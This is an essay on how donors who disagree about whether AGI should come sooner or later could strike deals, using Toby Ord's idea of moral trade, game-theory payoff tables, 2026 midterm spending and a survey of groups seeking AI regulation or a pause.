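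Donors with different first choices can more easily agree on a second. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes one camp that wants its own company or country to build superintelligence first, and another that wants nobody to race. Many people in both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but a 2025 statement on superintelligence divided them. People who agree about the danger but disagree about the pace of development could still value better tests for deceptive AI.

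*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a similar case. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. An onlooker suggests that they both give to Oxfam instead. Each would rather give their own $1,000 to their side of the gun debate, but would prefer that Oxfam get $2,000 than that their donations cancel out.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views. The donors in the 2012 thread had the same aim but disagreed about the facts, so their deal would, strictly speaking, be ordinary trade, like a sale between two investors who disagree about a company's prospects. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of trade. But evidence can settle a dispute about facts, and a donor who meets an equally well-informed person with the opposite view has a reason to become less confident. That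 makes a compromise more attractive than it would be for Rebecca and Christopher.

### Two donors with $100,000 each

Suppose Nora wants AGI sooner and Ben wants it later. Each scores outcomes in points, where one point is the good they think $1,000 does when spent on their own first choice. Each thinks $1,000 spent on the other's first choice does one point of harm. Both think $1,000 spent on safety research does 0.6 points of good. Suppose also, for simplicity, that Nora doesn't expect to get her investment back.

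| | Ben funds a campaign for a ban | Ben funds safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Nora funds an AGI firm | Nora 0, Ben 0 | Nora 160, Ben −40 |
| Nora funds safety research | Nora −40, Ben 160 | Nora 120, Ben 120 |

If Nora and Ben act alone, they both score 0. If they agree to fund research, they both score 120. But each can gain another 40 points by secretly going back to their first choice, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Goodwill alone is therefore not enough, and Nora and Ben need a deal they can rely on.

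The deal makes sense even if both donors are very overconfident. If each thinks the other's money is only half as effective as their own, they expect to score 50 by acting alone, much less than the 120 they expect from the deal. Even if each thinks the other's money would have no effect, they expect to score only 100 alone. With a poorer second choice, rated at 20%, the deal is worth only 40 points. Each would then accept it only if they thought the other's money did at least 60% as much harm as their own did good.

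Now suppose they both learn that the campaign is four times as effective as they thought, but the value of research hasn't changed. For every $1,000 Ben gives the campaign, he gains four points and Nora loses four.

| | Nora's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both act alone | −300 | 300 |
| Both give $100,000 to research | 120 | 120 |
| Nora gives $100,000 to research; Ben gives $25,000 to research and $75,000 to the campaign | −225 | 375 |

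Ben would now refuse an equal swap, because he would lose 180 points. But $25,000 of his campaign money cancels all of Nora's investment, so if he moves that amount and she moves her $100,000, each gains 75 points. If Nora moves her $100,000, both do better than acting alone as long as Ben moves between about $9,000 and $47,000. How much he moves within that range depends on how well they bargain.

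Ord suggests a market that could handle such differences. A donor might offer to give up to $6,000 to one charity, but agree to withdraw a dollar for every 80 cents withdrawn from the opposing charity. A website would match compatible offers and send the remaining money to the charities. Ben would want Nora's side to withdraw at least $2.13 for each dollar he withdrew.

### Why such deals are hard to make

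Ord calls the first obstacle factual trust, meaning confidence that the other person is keeping the bargain. Donors can show each other receipts, or put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. But Nora could show a receipt for her gift to research and still have bought AI shares with other money. Friends who renew a deal each year have more reason to be honest, since cheating could end an arrangement they both value.

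Bad relations between the two camps make trust harder. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Holly Elmore calls working at an AI lab "evil" and says she has given up trying to persuade effective altruists. A supporter of her group and a supporter of Anthropic may not want to negotiate at all.

Counterfactual trust is even harder to establish. Ben has to believe that Nora would have funded the AGI firm without the deal, which nobody can prove and Nora herself may not know.

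This becomes a serious problem when other investors would replace her. Suppose they would supply 90% of her money if she withdrew. By her own estimate, her investment then does only 10 points of good, while the same money would do 60 in research. Once she realises this, she should switch to research even if Ben offers nothing in return. If he has already promised to drop his campaign in exchange, he scores 120 instead of 160. If Nora promises only to stay out of the firm and keeps her money, Ben scores 60 instead of the 90 he would score without a deal.

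A campaign donor should therefore be wary of a swap with someone who plans to buy listed shares, because other buyers would almost certainly take those shares anyway. A swap makes more sense with an investor whose money could determine whether a start-up gets its first funding. Even then, the campaign donor should insist that the investor's money go to the agreed cause.

Deals can also reward threats. If donors become known for paying people not to fund AGI firms, someone with no interest in AGI could announce an investment just to collect the payment. Ord gives the example of a person who starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. He thinks such threats could eliminate much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but are unlikely to make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers. Ben could protect himself by dealing only with people who were funding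 AGI firms before they heard of such swaps.

The law has stopped at least one attempt to create a market. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to collect donations for both parties, send matching amounts to charities and give the surplus to the party that had raised more. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, but the commissioners split three to three, and the site closed before making any swaps. Ord knew of no legal barrier to a similar site for donations that aren't election contributions.

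### The 2026 midterms

The two sides of the AI debate oppose each other most visibly in election spending. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First, a funding network that wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms by its own count, and Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Alex Bores, who had designed New York's AI law, lost a primary in the state after Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

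If those dollars had cancelled one for one, the two sides could have given $16 million to something they both valued and left Bores with the same $7 million advantage. His defeat suggests that the two sides' dollars may not have been equally effective. Opponents of regulation also have an advantage in Congress, where blocking a bill is easier than getting it through both houses and past a veto. Supporters might therefore have to withdraw more than a dollar for each dollar their opponents withdrew.

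Ord points out that opposing campaigns can have benefits that both sides recognise, such as a better-educated public. That benefit was probably small here. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes generic advertisements about local jobs and standing up to drug companies. But much of the two networks' money did not directly compete, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

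OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned donation without any deal. He had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. Persuading a donor's colleagues can sometimes achieve what a swap would, without anyone having to give up their own campaign.

### When finding out is worth more than acting

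Unlike most compromises, strategy research could end the disagreement. If Nora and Ben spent $50,000 on a study that showed them who was right, they could spend their remaining $150,000 on the same side.

The study's value to one donor depends on how confident that donor already is. Let *p* be the chance that the donor's first guess is right, *c* the fraction of the money spent on the study, and *q* the chance that the study settles the question. If money on the wrong side does as much harm as money on the right side does good, paying for the study is better than acting when

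(1 − *c*) × [*q* + (1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1)] > 2*p* − 1

Suppose Ben is 60% sure that AGI should come later. Giving everything to the campaign has an expected value of only 20 points, because the 40% chance of doing harm cancels most of the benefit. He should be willing to spend half his money on a study if it has more than a 25% chance of settling the question in time for him to act on the answer. If he is 90% sure, the campaign's expected value is 80 points, and no study could justify spending half his money.

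Donors have little reason to expect a quick answer to the biggest question, which is how fast AI development should go. Fourteen years after Muehlhauser's post, Bostrom, Amodei and Lifland have all studied the problem and still disagree about pace. In the 2012 thread, one commenter predicted that technical work would show how hard the problem was and which designs were promising. Another doubted that studying one path to AGI would reveal which other paths were dangerous.

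Narrower questions may be a better use of the money. Michael Dickens reviewed the evidence on protests after donating to two groups that organise them (*Where I Am Donating in 2025*, 2025). He found better evidence than he expected that peaceful nationwide protests help their cause, but no good evidence about small ones. He then planned to give another $40,000 to one of the groups. Nora and Ben could choose a question like this together and write down beforehand which answers would change their minds.

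### Groups that want regulation or a pause

In 2012, Muehlhauser knew of no group campaigning to regulate or ban AGI, so the conflict discussed in the thread was largely hypothetical. Donors can now fund several such groups.

| Group | What it wants | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | A pause in AI development | Projected budget of $440,000 for a year; goal of raising $1 million for 2026 |
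| PauseAI, a separate international group | A pause, secured by a treaty | Less than $600,000 in its first three years |
| MIRI | A halt to the race to superintelligence | Spent $13.4 million in 2023 and 2024, some of it on research |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million spent on the 2026 midterms |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger safeguards | At least $1.3 million spent on the 2026 midterms |

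The last figure comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Dickens also reviewed ControlAI, which began in Britain, expanded to the United States in 2025 and seeks a pause. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the AI Policy Network campaign for regulation. Gifts to these four aren't tax-deductible in the United States, and donor-advised funds can't support political groups. ARI may still need small donors for its election work, because the law limits how much each person can give.

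The groups that want a pause have much less money than the largest group that wants regulation. Ben's $100,000 would cover almost a quarter of PauseAI US's projected budget, but less than 0.2% of what Public First spent on the midterms. Large funders with stakes in AGI firms may also be reluctant to support pause campaigns. The campaigns may not succeed even with more money. Dickens expects the plan to pause AI to fail, but supports it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

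Donors who worry that AGI is coming too fast can try to slow it directly by funding these groups. In 2012, such donors could mostly just hope that safety researchers would finish their work before AGI arrived. Someone like Nora wouldn't see a pause campaign as a compromise, but she might support a law requiring independent safety tests if it didn't delay AGI much.

Investing and campaigning can also overlap. Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). An investor whose money went to Anthropic may therefore have helped pay for a campaign to regulate the company. Tallinn owns shares in Anthropic and finances the fund that has supported PauseAI US.

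A donor who invests in an AGI company and also funds a campaign for a pause isn't necessarily working against himself. Ord imagines a man who worries about climate change but wants to fly to Paris, and pays to offset twice the flight's emissions. Similarly, if someone buys a small number of listed Anthropic shares, a modest gift to an effective campaign for a pause could more than make up for the purchase's slight effect on the pace of AGI.
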